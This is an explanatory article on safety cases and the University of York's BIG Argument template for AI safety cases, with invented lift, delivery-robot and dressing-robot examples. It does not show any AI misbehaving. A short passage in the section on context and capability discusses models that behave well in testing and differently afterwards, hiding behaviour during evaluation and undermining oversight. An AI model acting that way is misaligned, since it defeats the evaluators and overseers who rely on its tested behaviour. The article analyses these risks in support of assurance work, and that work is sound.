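# The BIG Argument: structuring safety cases for autonomous and AI-enabled systems

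## Safety cases and how they are written down

The BIG Argument is a template for arguing that a system which contains artificial intelligence (AI) is acceptably safe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published it in March 2025 in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects social and technical considerations, and a grounded one follows established safety engineering practice. Engineers use the template to produce a safety case. Safety cases have existed for about sixty years, and most of the method has nothing to do with AI.

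The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which British defence contractors follow when their contract requires it. The 2007 issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The 2023 issue uses nearly the same words but refers to a "product, service or system", as Inge, Gardner and Brooking note in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*.

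The Ministry of Defence distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one moment and records how far the safety work has got. Its guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for reports at several points (before user trials, before production and before entry into service), while the case itself grows from the first concept onwards. Inge and colleagues describe the case as starting with a claim that engineers could feasibly make a system safe and ending with a claim that crews maintain and operate it safely.

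Nuclear engineers use the term "safety case" more loosely. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), it covers all the documents an operator uses to demonstrate safety. For Habli and colleagues, by contrast, a safety case is above all a shared way of thinking about and managing safety, and the report is only a written record of it.

### Hazards, risks and requirements

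An invented example will help here: a passenger lift in an office building.

A hazard is a state or event in a system that could lead to harm. For example, a lift car moving with its doors open is a hazard, and a passenger falling into the shaft is an accident that could result. Hazards like this usually don't lead to an accident, so engineers look for them directly instead of waiting for accidents to reveal them. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

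Defence Standard 00-56 gives contractors an order of preference for reducing risk. They eliminate the hazard if they can. If they can't, they use engineered measures, such as a lock that cuts power to a lift's motor whenever the doors are open. Their last resort is measures that depend on people, such as training, procedures or a sign asking passengers to stand clear. The chosen measure leads to a safety requirement, a condition that the system or one of its parts must meet so that a hazard is adequately controlled. For the lift, the requirement is that the motor has no power unless the doors are locked. The Ministry of Defence also obliges contractors to keep records that connect each hazard to its safety requirements, so that a reader can trace the connection in either direction.

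Some risk remains once all the measures are in place, and engineers call it residual risk. The 2007 standard does not define the term, but it does specify who may accept this risk. The contractor and the duty holder (the Ministry official responsible for managing the system's safety) must agree that the evidence is sufficient and that every risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and at worst tolerable. A risk is ALARP once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Employers in Britain have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The standard's definition of "safe" therefore allows some risk, and Habli and colleagues' term "acceptably safe" means much the same.

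Any such claim holds only within an operating context, meaning the conditions, places, people and tasks for which a system is claimed to be safe. The office lift may be safe for eight people with monthly maintenance, but that claim does not cover using it to move hospital beds.

### Why industries adopted safety cases

Barrell, then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to shortcomings in regulation. The history of safety cases in Britain fits this observation well.

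The history of safety cases begins in 1957, when a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The fire led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues date the nuclear industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965, the year Parliament consolidated the early statutes in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Today a nuclear site licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

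Offshore oil was the next industry to adopt safety cases. In July 1988, explosions and fires on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990). According to The Independent, he found that the government's attachment to narrowly prescriptive regulations had set offshore safety back by "many years", even though the law for workplaces on land had already moved towards setting goals. New regulations in 1992 put some of his principal recommendations into force (Health and Safety Executive, 1995). They required every installation to have a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before operations began. Operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995, according to Baily (1996).

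Railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. High-rise housing adopted them after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. In England the duty now covers buildings that contain at least two homes and are at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall. Under the government guidance *Preparing a safety case report*, one "principal accountable person" must write a report on the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke.

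Along with the safety case, these industries adopted goal-based regulation. The regulator sets a goal, such as that no passenger can fall into a lift shaft, rather than prescribing the means, such as a particular type of lock on every lift door. The operator chooses the means and uses the safety case to show that they work. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning is that the people who develop and run a system are best placed to decide how to make it safe, and that prescriptive standards fall behind wherever technology changes quickly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the same reasoning against a proposal to turn safety arguments for the most capable AI models into fixed standards, which they think would lose the flexibility that justified safety cases in the first place.

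In practice, regimes mix the two styles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does not prescribe a format, but the high-rise guidance has a long checklist that includes the width of the stairs and the type of balcony. Owners who cannot find a piece of information have to explain how they looked for it. Goals also make the regulator's work harder, because judging an argument is harder than checking a lock against a specification.

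There is some disagreement about who a safety case is mainly for. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, say its main purpose is to demonstrate safety to the regulator. For the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the main purpose is to give operators the information they need to run the plant safely. The second view seems healthier, because a case written only to satisfy an inspector can easily become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this danger. Critics still see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

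### Drawing the argument

It is hard to see which piece of evidence supports which claim in a long prose document, so many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, name two notations in wide use: Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The two are similar at a basic level, but GSN has extra symbols for the context and assumptions behind an argument. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains its definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

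Part of the lift's safety case, in GSN, might have these seven nodes:

| Node | Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Rectangle | The lift is acceptably safe for carrying passengers |
| C1 | Context | Box with rounded ends | Office building, up to eight people, monthly maintenance |
| S1 | Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over each identified hazard |
| A1 | Assumption | Oval marked A | The list of hazards is complete |
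| J1 | Justification | Oval marked J | The lift regulator accepts hazard-by-hazard arguments |
| G2 | Goal | Rectangle | The door lock adequately controls the hazard "car moves with doors open" |
| Sn1 | Solution | Circle | Test report on the door lock |

A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that is either true or false. A solution refers to an item of evidence rather than making a claim, so its text is a noun phrase. The strategy describes the reasoning that leads from G2 (and its sister goals for other hazards) up to G1. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, here from G1 to S1, then to G2, then to Sn1. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context, the assumption and the justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

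The context C1 is attached to G1 but applies to everything below it, so the test report has to be valid for a lift carrying eight people. The assumption A1 likewise applies to the whole argument below S1, and it is by definition a statement deliberately left unsubstantiated. If a hazard has been missed, G1 can be false even if every branch of the diagram is sound. The justification J1 applies only to S1 and gives a reason for arguing hazard by hazard.

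A real lift has other hazards, such as overspeeding. If the team has not yet worked out that branch, they mark its goal as undeveloped by drawing a hollow diamond underneath. If the overspeed brake comes from a supplier who has already argued that it works, that argument can stay in a module, a self-contained part of the safety case that supports, or draws support from, other parts. Its symbol is a rectangle with a small tab at the top left, like a folder. The lift team cites the module through an "away goal", a node that repeats one of the module's claims without the argument for it. By drawing that link, the team also asserts that the context of the supplier's argument is consistent with their own. If the supplier tested the brake only with six people in the car, the link is a mistake, even if the supplier's argument is good.

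The SCSC states explicitly that GSN documents what an author asserts and does not establish that it is true. Drawing the argument helps critics, who can point to a particular node or arrow and ask what justifies it.

### Patterns

Most of the lift's argument would apply to any lift. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in for each system. The blanks are written in curly brackets, so G1 becomes "{Lift} is acceptably safe for carrying passengers in {building}". A small triangle under a node shows that its blanks have not yet been filled in. Filling in a pattern with the claims, context and evidence of a real system is called instantiation.

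Patterns also need a way to leave the shape of the argument open, and GSN has three marks on the arrows for this:

- A solid ball means "one or more". The branch below it repeats as often as necessary, for the lift once per hazard, and a label can fix the number or allow zero.
- A solid diamond means a choice. With the label "1 of 3", a team might argue that it has eliminated a hazard, or controlled it by engineering, or controlled it by procedure.
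- A hollow ball means that the branch is optional. An argument about firefighters using the lift would be one, since some buildings have no need of it.

The SCSC gives the example of software that controls fuel in an aircraft engine. Its pattern has a single branch for "hazard" and, below that, a single branch for "contribution", meaning a way the software might help cause the hazard. Instantiating the pattern produces two hazards. Fuel starvation has three contributions (distribution, pumps and the cut-off valve), and fuel exhaustion has two (monitoring and jettison). The five resulting claims at the bottom each need their own support.

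Inge and colleagues warn that people who use a ready-made argument may take its top claim for granted. Their example is a team that writes that "documentation" controls a hazard. They point out that the team has to name the documents, and somebody has to check that those documents contain the relevant details for that system. For the same reason, the SCSC wants every pattern to come with a description of when it applies and what work remains after someone has used it.

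### What machine learning changes

The lift is an easy example because its engineers can state in one sentence what the door lock must do, build the lock to meet that requirement and test it.

A machine-learning model that finds pedestrians in camera images learns its behaviour from training examples, so it has no hand-written rules for a reviewer to read. The data therefore becomes part of the evidence. Habli and colleagues include the completeness of the training and test data, and the model's robustness, among the AI-specific issues that a safety case has to address. The model also lacks a complete specification, because nobody can write a definition of a pedestrian that covers every coat, pushchair and half-hidden child. Testers cannot simply compare the model with its specification, as they could for the lock.

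The surroundings differ too. Designers know what is in a closed lift shaft, but they can't predict everything that will appear on an open road. Habli and colleagues argue that established safety practice depends on a high degree of control over the system and its environment, and that engineers lose this control when they hand driving or diagnosis to AI. A1 was a fairly safe assumption for the lift, but a team building a driverless car would have to argue for it at length.

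## The structure of the BIG Argument

When Habli and colleagues published the BIG Argument in March 2025, research on safety cases for AI had split in two. Some researchers studied AI with a defined job, usually by asking a narrow question, such as how robust a neural network is at detecting pedestrians or who is liable when a clinical AI tool contributes to a misdiagnosis. Others studied frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and asked whether one could help somebody attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues value narrow studies because they can offer stronger and more detailed evidence, and they call the work on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential". But a hospital or car manufacturer that wanted to build a general-purpose model into a product that can hurt people would have found little help in either kind of research. No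 one had answered a question they regard as central, "how does the whole safety argument come together?"

Three of the BIG Argument's four parts come from methods that York had already published: AMLAS in 2021, SACE in 2022 and PRAISE in 2024. The fourth part, which covers general-purpose models, is new, as are the connections between all four. In its launch announcement, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) called the work a "world-first comprehensive safety argument". Habli, quoted in the same announcement, called it "an actionable position paper" and a first step. Habli's description fits better, because the paper sets out a structure and illustrates pieces of it.

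The Centre mentions grocery delivery robots as one possible application, and the example here is an invented version of this. A supermarket runs a fleet of small delivery robots on city pavements. Each robot has a camera and a model that finds pedestrians in the images. Customers can also ask a shopping assistant questions, such as whether a cake contains nuts. The assistant uses a large language model from an outside supplier.

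### Balanced, integrated and grounded

A balanced safety case sets out its safety argument clearly enough for the people affected, or their representatives, to weigh it against their other interests. Suppose the supermarket reduces collisions by withdrawing its robots from streets with broken pavements, and those streets are mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The fleet becomes safer, but poor customers get worse service. Habli and colleagues consider such trade-offs often inevitable, but they object to safety gained "unjustifiably" at the expense of other values. The supermarket's safety case would be unbalanced if it included the fall in collisions but left out who lost the service and why that was acceptable.

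In an integrated safety case, a discovery about a social or ethical claim can change a technical claim, and vice versa. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends drugs for sepsis, where a clinical risk to the patient becomes a penalty in the model's training. For the delivery robots, the engineers might rely on a remote operator to take over whenever the camera model is unsure. This works only if the control room has enough staff and they feel free to stop a robot that is already running late. An integrated case therefore has to cover the control room as well as the handover software.

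In a grounded safety case, evidence about AI has to relate to hazards and a stated operating context, and the effort put into controlling a risk depends on its size. Offering an accuracy score as proof of safety does not meet this standard. Habli and colleagues describe a set of image classifiers whose accuracy on a standard test ranged from 47% to 85%. When researchers added haze to the images, performance fell, and the best model in light haze was not the best in thick haze. The supermarket could not tell from the accuracy scores which model to use in fog, or whether any of them was good enough.

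Integration and grounding overlap, since a test score with no link to a hazard is neither integrated nor grounded. Balance is more distinct and departs most from tradition, because a conventional safety case can be complete without any claim about privacy or fairness.

### How the modules connect

The top-level diagram is a GSN pattern with four kinds of argument module. The AI Ethics Argument is at the top, supported by one or more AI System Safety Argument modules. Each of these covers a whole system, including the people who operate it and safeguards such as monitors and backups. The system can be a physical thing, like a vehicle, or a procedure, like drug discovery. One or more model modules support each system module. Each model has either a Purpose-specific AI Model Safety Argument or a General-Purpose AI Model Safety Argument. The pattern is a template, so the modules still need their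 blanks filled in and their arguments developed.

Habli and colleagues use aviation to explain why there may be several system modules. An AI-enabled navigation capability might involve one system on the ground and another in the aircraft. Each system might need its own safety argument, but both arguments would belong to the same aviation safety case, under one ethics argument.

The supermarket's safety case would have a similar structure. The robots and the shopping assistant are separate systems with different hazards, so each would have its own system module. The robots' module would depend on a purpose-specific module for the camera model.

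The assistant is more complicated, because its language model is general-purpose and the supermarket has adapted it to one task. The diagram has an optional link for this situation, which lets a general-purpose module support a purpose-specific one. The supermarket might adapt the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents, here the current ingredient lists, and passes them to the model with the customer's question. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying RAG in the purpose-specific argument. That seems right, because whether the ingredient lists are complete and up to date depends on this supermarket and its products.

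Each kind of module has its own top claim and its own source for the argument pattern that supports it. PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) provides the pattern for the ethics argument, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) for the system argument, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the argument about purpose-specific models. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapted a scheme that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024). Under that scheme, developers argue that a model either cannot cause a catastrophe or is under adequate control.

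| Module | Top claim | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Argument | Benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on human autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected | PRAISE |
| AI System Safety Argument | "{AI System (AIS)} is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life" | SACE |
| Purpose-specific AI Model Safety Argument | "ML Model satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment" | AMLAS |
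| General-Purpose AI Model Safety Argument | "GPAI capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) | Adapted from Clymer and colleagues |

The ethics claim is at the top, so the whole argument is about more than safety. The supermarket could meet every safety requirement and its case could still fail, for example if pedestrians who never order groceries bear all the risk of collisions and get no benefit.

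Habli and colleagues have worked out the connection between a system and a purpose-specific model more fully than the other connections. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for not fully exploring how arguments about machine learning fit into system-level safety cases. The BIG Argument partly answers this criticism. In the system module, engineers turn hazards into safety requirements and allocate some of them to the model. The top claim of the model's module is that the model meets the requirements allocated to it. A reviewer can therefore trace the hazard of a robot hitting a child to a requirement for how far away the model must detect children, and then to the pictures of half-hidden children in the test data. Habli and colleagues regard this traceability as a basis for holding people accountable.

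A change to the system can also reduce what engineers have to show about the model. Habli and colleagues describe a drone with an AI component that stabilises its flight. If a separate monitor blocks any command for a sudden, large change of direction before it reaches the propellers, the component contributes less to the risk of a collision, so the requirements on it may be less demanding.

The connection is looser for general-purpose models, because the top claim refers to "unacceptable outcomes" and not to requirements from the system above. The pattern requires a team to define unacceptable outcomes, so the supermarket could include a fatal allergic reaction. But Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, which, as Feakins and colleagues point out, they defined in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A team that used this threshold could complete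 the module truthfully without showing anything about nuts. The diagram also allows a general-purpose module to support a system directly, with no purpose-specific module in between. A reviewer would then find the gap only by comparing the definition with the system's list of hazards.

### Context and capability

The deeper cause of this looseness is that people who assess systems and people who assess frontier models usually mean different things by safety. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two approaches "downstream" and "upstream". Downstream safety is the safety of a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety concerns what a model can do regardless of the application, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

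A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The supermarket's language model might refuse every question about explosives and still tell a customer that a cake containing almonds is nut-free. A model that would explain bomb-making to anyone who asked could be acceptable for sorting ingredient lists overnight, if nobody outside the company could query it.

Context matters in a safety case because prompts, retrieved documents, connections to software tools and users' working habits all strongly shape how a model behaves. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and conclude that nobody can assess a model's safety properties independently of the surrounding system.

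Habli and colleagues add that descriptions of dangerous capabilities often depend on unstated context. One example, from Google DeepMind, is the capability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. This can lead to harm only if a non-expert has hostile intentions, access to the model and the means to act on what it provides. They conclude that the model cannot cause harm on its own, and that protection depends partly on the software and society around it.

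This argument is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. If a model can behave well during tests and differently afterwards, tests of the whole system become unreliable too, even in its exact context of use. The supermarket could not fix this by describing its shop more carefully. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing and undermining oversight, are a concern in any context. They compare such capabilities to a common cause failure, in which a single cause makes several parts of a system fail together. They recommend establishing with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, without labelling the behaviour safe or unsafe, and assessing the safety risk as soon as the context of deployment is known.

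The general-purpose module may still share a weakness of capability-based safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues criticise for mostly judging a finished model at the point of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the safety argument. Habli and colleagues list evidence for general-purpose models that comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They concede that designing for safety from the start is perhaps one of the hardest things to achieve with frontier AI, given how companies develop it, and suggest applying the principle to how a product uses the model instead.

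### What the diagram leaves open

The diagram shows which arguments support which, but not how strong the evidence has to be. Two supermarkets could fill in the same template, one with a week of trials in an empty car park and the other with a year on busy streets, and their top-level diagrams would look identical. Habli and colleagues adapted the structure from work by Clymer and colleagues, but left out the ratings that addressed strength. Clymer and colleagues had rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could provide at best, and how well they would hold up for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

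The template does offer some help with strength. In the system module, black squares mark where a team should attach a confidence argument, a separate argument for why a claim or piece of context deserves trust. One is next to the list of hazardous scenarios, because the whole module depends on that list being complete. Habli and colleagues also expect more detailed argument and evidence for systems that are more critical, novel or uncertain.

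No one could reasonably expect a single threshold to suit both a shopping assistant and an aircraft. Goal-based regulation leaves such judgements to the people who run a system and the regulator who reviews their case. The drawback is that a completed BIG diagram is not evidence of a strong case, and a regulator who receives one must still do most of the work of assessing it.

The other difficulty is handling change. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model behind the shopping assistant with a newer version. The evaluations in the general-purpose module now describe a model the supermarket no longer uses. The purpose-specific module may also be out of date, because the new version might read ingredient lists differently. The links in the diagram show the supermarket which modules to check, but not which claims still hold, which tests to repeat or whether to keep the assistant in service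 in the meantime. An update like this can also make the contexts of two linked modules inconsistent without changing the diagram.

The supermarket may not know that anything has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update proprietary language models without notice and outside the control of the companies that depend on them, whereas aircraft software is frozen after certification.

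Changes can also start at the top of the diagram. If the supermarket begins to deliver medicines, wrong answers from the assistant become more dangerous, the system needs new safety requirements, and old test results may provide little evidence that the model meets them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their paper as focused on structure. They recommend using the template within a process of repeated monitoring and updating, so that the safety case changes with the system.

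### Use so far

Habli and colleagues end their paper by calling for case studies of safety cases for actual AI systems. The paper includes eight worked examples: one for the ethics argument, three for the system argument, three for purpose-specific models and one for general-purpose models. The examples cover different systems, including a dressing robot, a satellite and a hospital treatment model, and none applies the whole structure to a single system.

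As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete safety case based on the BIG Argument. The University of York's web page for the template, *The BIG Argument*, offers the paper and a guidance brochure but no worked example. This gap matters most for the newest parts of the template. Engineers have used SACE and AMLAS on real systems, but there is no public example of a finished general-purpose module supporting a finished system module, with an ethics argument above both.

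The component methods are much more established. In *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes AMLAS and SACE as "actively used and recommended" by organisations, regulators and government. The difference also showed at the Centre's first symposium, attended by more than 100 people from engineering, safety assurance and regulation. According to the Centre's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), the programme covered how industry and regulators apply York's guidance. The discussion of the BIG Argument explored how to bring ethics into a safety case and what to do about large language models.

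Other researchers have so far mostly cited the template or built on parts of it:

- Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, list it among recent methods. They then design their own patterns for cars that take instructions in ordinary language, because existing methods had no pattern for a passenger who asks the car to do something dangerous. They try these patterns on SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator.
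- Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What’s Your Context*, take the BIG Argument as their foundation and add considerations for engineers who build closed-source general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. Their paper appraises existing methods and restates open problems.
- In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the same three researchers draw a GSN argument for a frontier model, with branches for deceptive behaviour and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. They cite the BIG Argument at several points, and name it among the frameworks that later work could build on, but their diagram does not follow its template.

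York also has projects that are close to the template, though it hasn't announced them as uses of it. In April 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy won £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, to study frontier AI in fully automated driving. The plan, described in the Centre's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), includes a safety case for the driving system, with tests in simulation.

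The closest example of a full case may be Aftab's (2025) York doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*. Aftab analysed the hazards of a conversational agent that NHS hospitals already use, derived safety requirements for the system, its machine-learning model and the model's data, built a safety case in GSN, and interviewed stakeholders about the method. The findings suggest that the method improves traceability and helps engineers identify context-dependent failures. A BIG case for the same agent would also need a top-level ethics argument about how the agent's benefits and risks are distributed among patients and staff.

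## A robot that helps people dress: sharing risks and benefits fairly

Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethics argument with a robot that helps people with long-term physical conditions get dressed at home. The robot comes from a 2022 paper, *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, in which Townsend, Paterson and colleagues used it to demonstrate a method for turning ethical principles into rules that a robot can follow. They call the work a proof of concept, and it predates the BIG Argument by more than two years. Nobody appears to have published a full ethics argument for the robot.

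The robot picks up clothes and guides the user into them, using cameras to track the user's posture and limbs. It takes instructions by voice or touch screen. It also controls the heating, lights and curtains, because someone who is undressed needs warmth and privacy. Its secondary job is to monitor the user's well-being, as a human carer naturally would. Software checks the user's voice and face for signs of distress, a smartwatch detects falls, and the robot can call a remote support team. The version in the University of Toronto's *DressAssist* also reminds the user to take medicine and provides some company.

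Many of these features help the user in one way and put them at risk in another. The cameras help the robot guide the user's arm into a sleeve without hurting them, but they also film the user partly naked. A video call shows the support team what is wrong, so one of Townsend and colleagues' draft rules has the robot make one when a distressed user is fully dressed. A user who refuses to get dressed or take medicine is exercising control over their own life, but may come to harm. Overruling them might keep them safe but undermine their dignity. Human carers handle such conflicts as they arise, but the robot's designers have to decide in advance how it should respond.

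### The PRAISE pattern

PRAISE is a pattern for arguing about all of these concerns together. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, which a journal published in 2024. They illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service. The pattern adapts four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the people affected benefit from the system.
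- Non-maleficence: the system does not cause unjustified harm. This covers physical injury, but also psychological harm, invasion of privacy, discrimination and lost jobs.
- Respect for human autonomy: people can live according to their own reasons. The system must not manipulate or deceive them, they need a chance to give or refuse informed consent, and they must be able to stop the machine.
- Justice: the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected.

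Transparency supports all four core principles. It covers how people designed and assessed the system, as well as what the system is doing and why. Porter and colleagues don't treat it as a core principle itself, partly because openness can also do harm. It would be unacceptable, for example, for a dressing robot to share everything it knew about its user.

The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated context, is ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that nobody affected "could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is reasonable only if it would hold up among people who are looking for terms that others could accept too. For example, a care company could not reasonably reject a safer robot just because it was slightly less profitable.

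### The justice argument, claim by claim

The justice argument directly supports the top claim, and it has two halves. In one half, the robot's maker argues separately that the robot provides benefits, does not cause unjustified harm and does not unduly limit anyone's autonomy. For every benefit, the maker has to identify what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the group that receives it. Hazards get the same treatment, with severity in place of importance. The maker records the results in three tables, which Porter and colleagues call matrices. An invented version for the dressing robot, merged into one table and much shortened, might look like this:

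| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | More independence at home | Bruises, distress, loss of privacy | Robot sometimes overrides an instruction |
| Human carers | Less routine work | Fewer paid hours | Must fit visits around the robot |
| Remote support staff | Paid work | Blame for accidents they could not prevent | Can act only through the robot |
| Visitors | None | Cameras film them | Nobody asked for their consent |
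| Care provider | Lower costs | Legal claims | None |

In the other half, the maker considers the columns together, partly to remove unacceptable combinations of roles. The clearest example is a group that bears risk and gets no benefit, as the visitors do. The maker might respond by having the cameras switch off when a second person enters the room. Porter and colleagues also object to leaving people uncompensated when they bear risk for a minimal benefit, which could apply to the carers. Their working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable if the maker cannot remove such a combination.

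The maker must also show that the robot does not entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues call a distribution of risks and benefits "equitable" if it takes account of existing injustice and treats people fairly in light of it, so it need not be equal. If the robot's speech recognition worked badly for people whose speech is slurred after a stroke, most users would still benefit, but some of those who most need help would get the least. A city could also entrench inequality by giving robots to people who rely on public care while richer people keep their human carers.

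The last claim is that the remaining trade-offs are justified. Porter and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives they trust, to reach agreement with a multidisciplinary team. They suggest using reflective equilibrium, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and propose changes until all three fit together. For example, users might feel uneasy about cameras in the bedroom, hear from engineers that the robot can work without storing images, and accept the cameras on that condition. The group has reached equilibrium when nobody has to make further "unpalatable compromises" to endorse the result.

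The main weakness is unequal bargaining power. A user who depends on the care provider may find it hard to refuse what the provider wants. Rawls's solution was for people to imagine that they don't know their place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that participants in a real meeting could do this. They would instead have everyone commit to finding an acceptable outcome, with strong representation for the most vulnerable and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on track. That seems sensible, but it does not guarantee agreement. Townsend and colleagues accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

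### From principles to rules

Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's criticism that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Part of the complaint is that an engineer cannot test a robot against the word "dignity". Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning principles into requirements, and they offer Townsend and colleagues' method as a possible remedy. It produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

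A group that might include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts by choosing the relevant principles and finding a practical stand-in for each. For autonomy, the stand-in might be the user's permission, which the robot can obtain through voice recognition. The group uses these pairings to write simple rules, looks for concerns that each rule raises, and adds exceptions to address them. They then check the amended rule for new concerns and repeat the process.

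Townsend and colleagues demonstrate this with the curtains:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. This respects autonomy.
2. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This protects privacy.
3. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. This avoids psychological harm.

The second step is debatable, because the privacy is the user's own and the user has asked for the curtains to be open. A human carer might mention that the neighbours can see in and then do as asked. Townsend and colleagues judge privacy more important in this setting, though they want the people involved to negotiate such trade-offs. Writing the decision as a rule at least lets a user find it and disagree with it.

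Other rules for the robot reflect other kinds of norm. A social rule requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above. A legal rule limits it to the minimum personal information. A cultural rule requires it to match clothes to the user's cultural preferences, unless the user wants something else.

Conflicts between rules are harder to spot as the rules multiply, so researchers have built software to help. SLEECVAL, a tool by Getir Yaman and colleagues, checks for conflicting and redundant rules, and their examples include the dressing robot. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for people without technical training. The tool combines four existing components that had proved effective and usable across nine case studies.

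### When a fallen user refuses help

The fullest worked example involves a different robot, ALMI, a prototype that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home with tasks such as cooking pasta. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for ALMI and considered what it should do if the user falls and doesn't want it to call for help.

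Preventing harm and respecting autonomy conflict when the robot finds the user on the floor. To prevent harm, the robot should call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user. To respect autonomy, the rule has an exception if the user does not agree to the call, in which case the robot must not make it for four minutes. Automated checks found two faults in this rule.

One fault is a conflict with another rule, which requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds just after the user has refused help, the robot must call within two minutes but is also banned from calling for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves time for the call. However, the user's refusal would then apply for less time after every fall, including the great majority that don't involve a fire. An exception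 for smoke alarms alone would interfere less with the user's autonomy.

The other fault is more alarming. Because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything, the original rule would stop the robot from ever calling for help for someone lying unconscious on the floor. Under the revised rule, the ban applies only if the user is responsive and refuses. The robot therefore now needs to be able to tell whether the user is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained model to check for a response.

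Once the rule is sound, engineers need evidence that the robot follows it. Calinescu and colleagues describe checking a mathematical model of a possible design in which engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software found a sequence of events that broke the rule. The user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients and agreed to a call, but the robot made the call only after five minutes. The engineers would have to change the design and repeat the check. A successful result could then go into the safety case as a GSN solution supporting a claim about how the robot handles falls.

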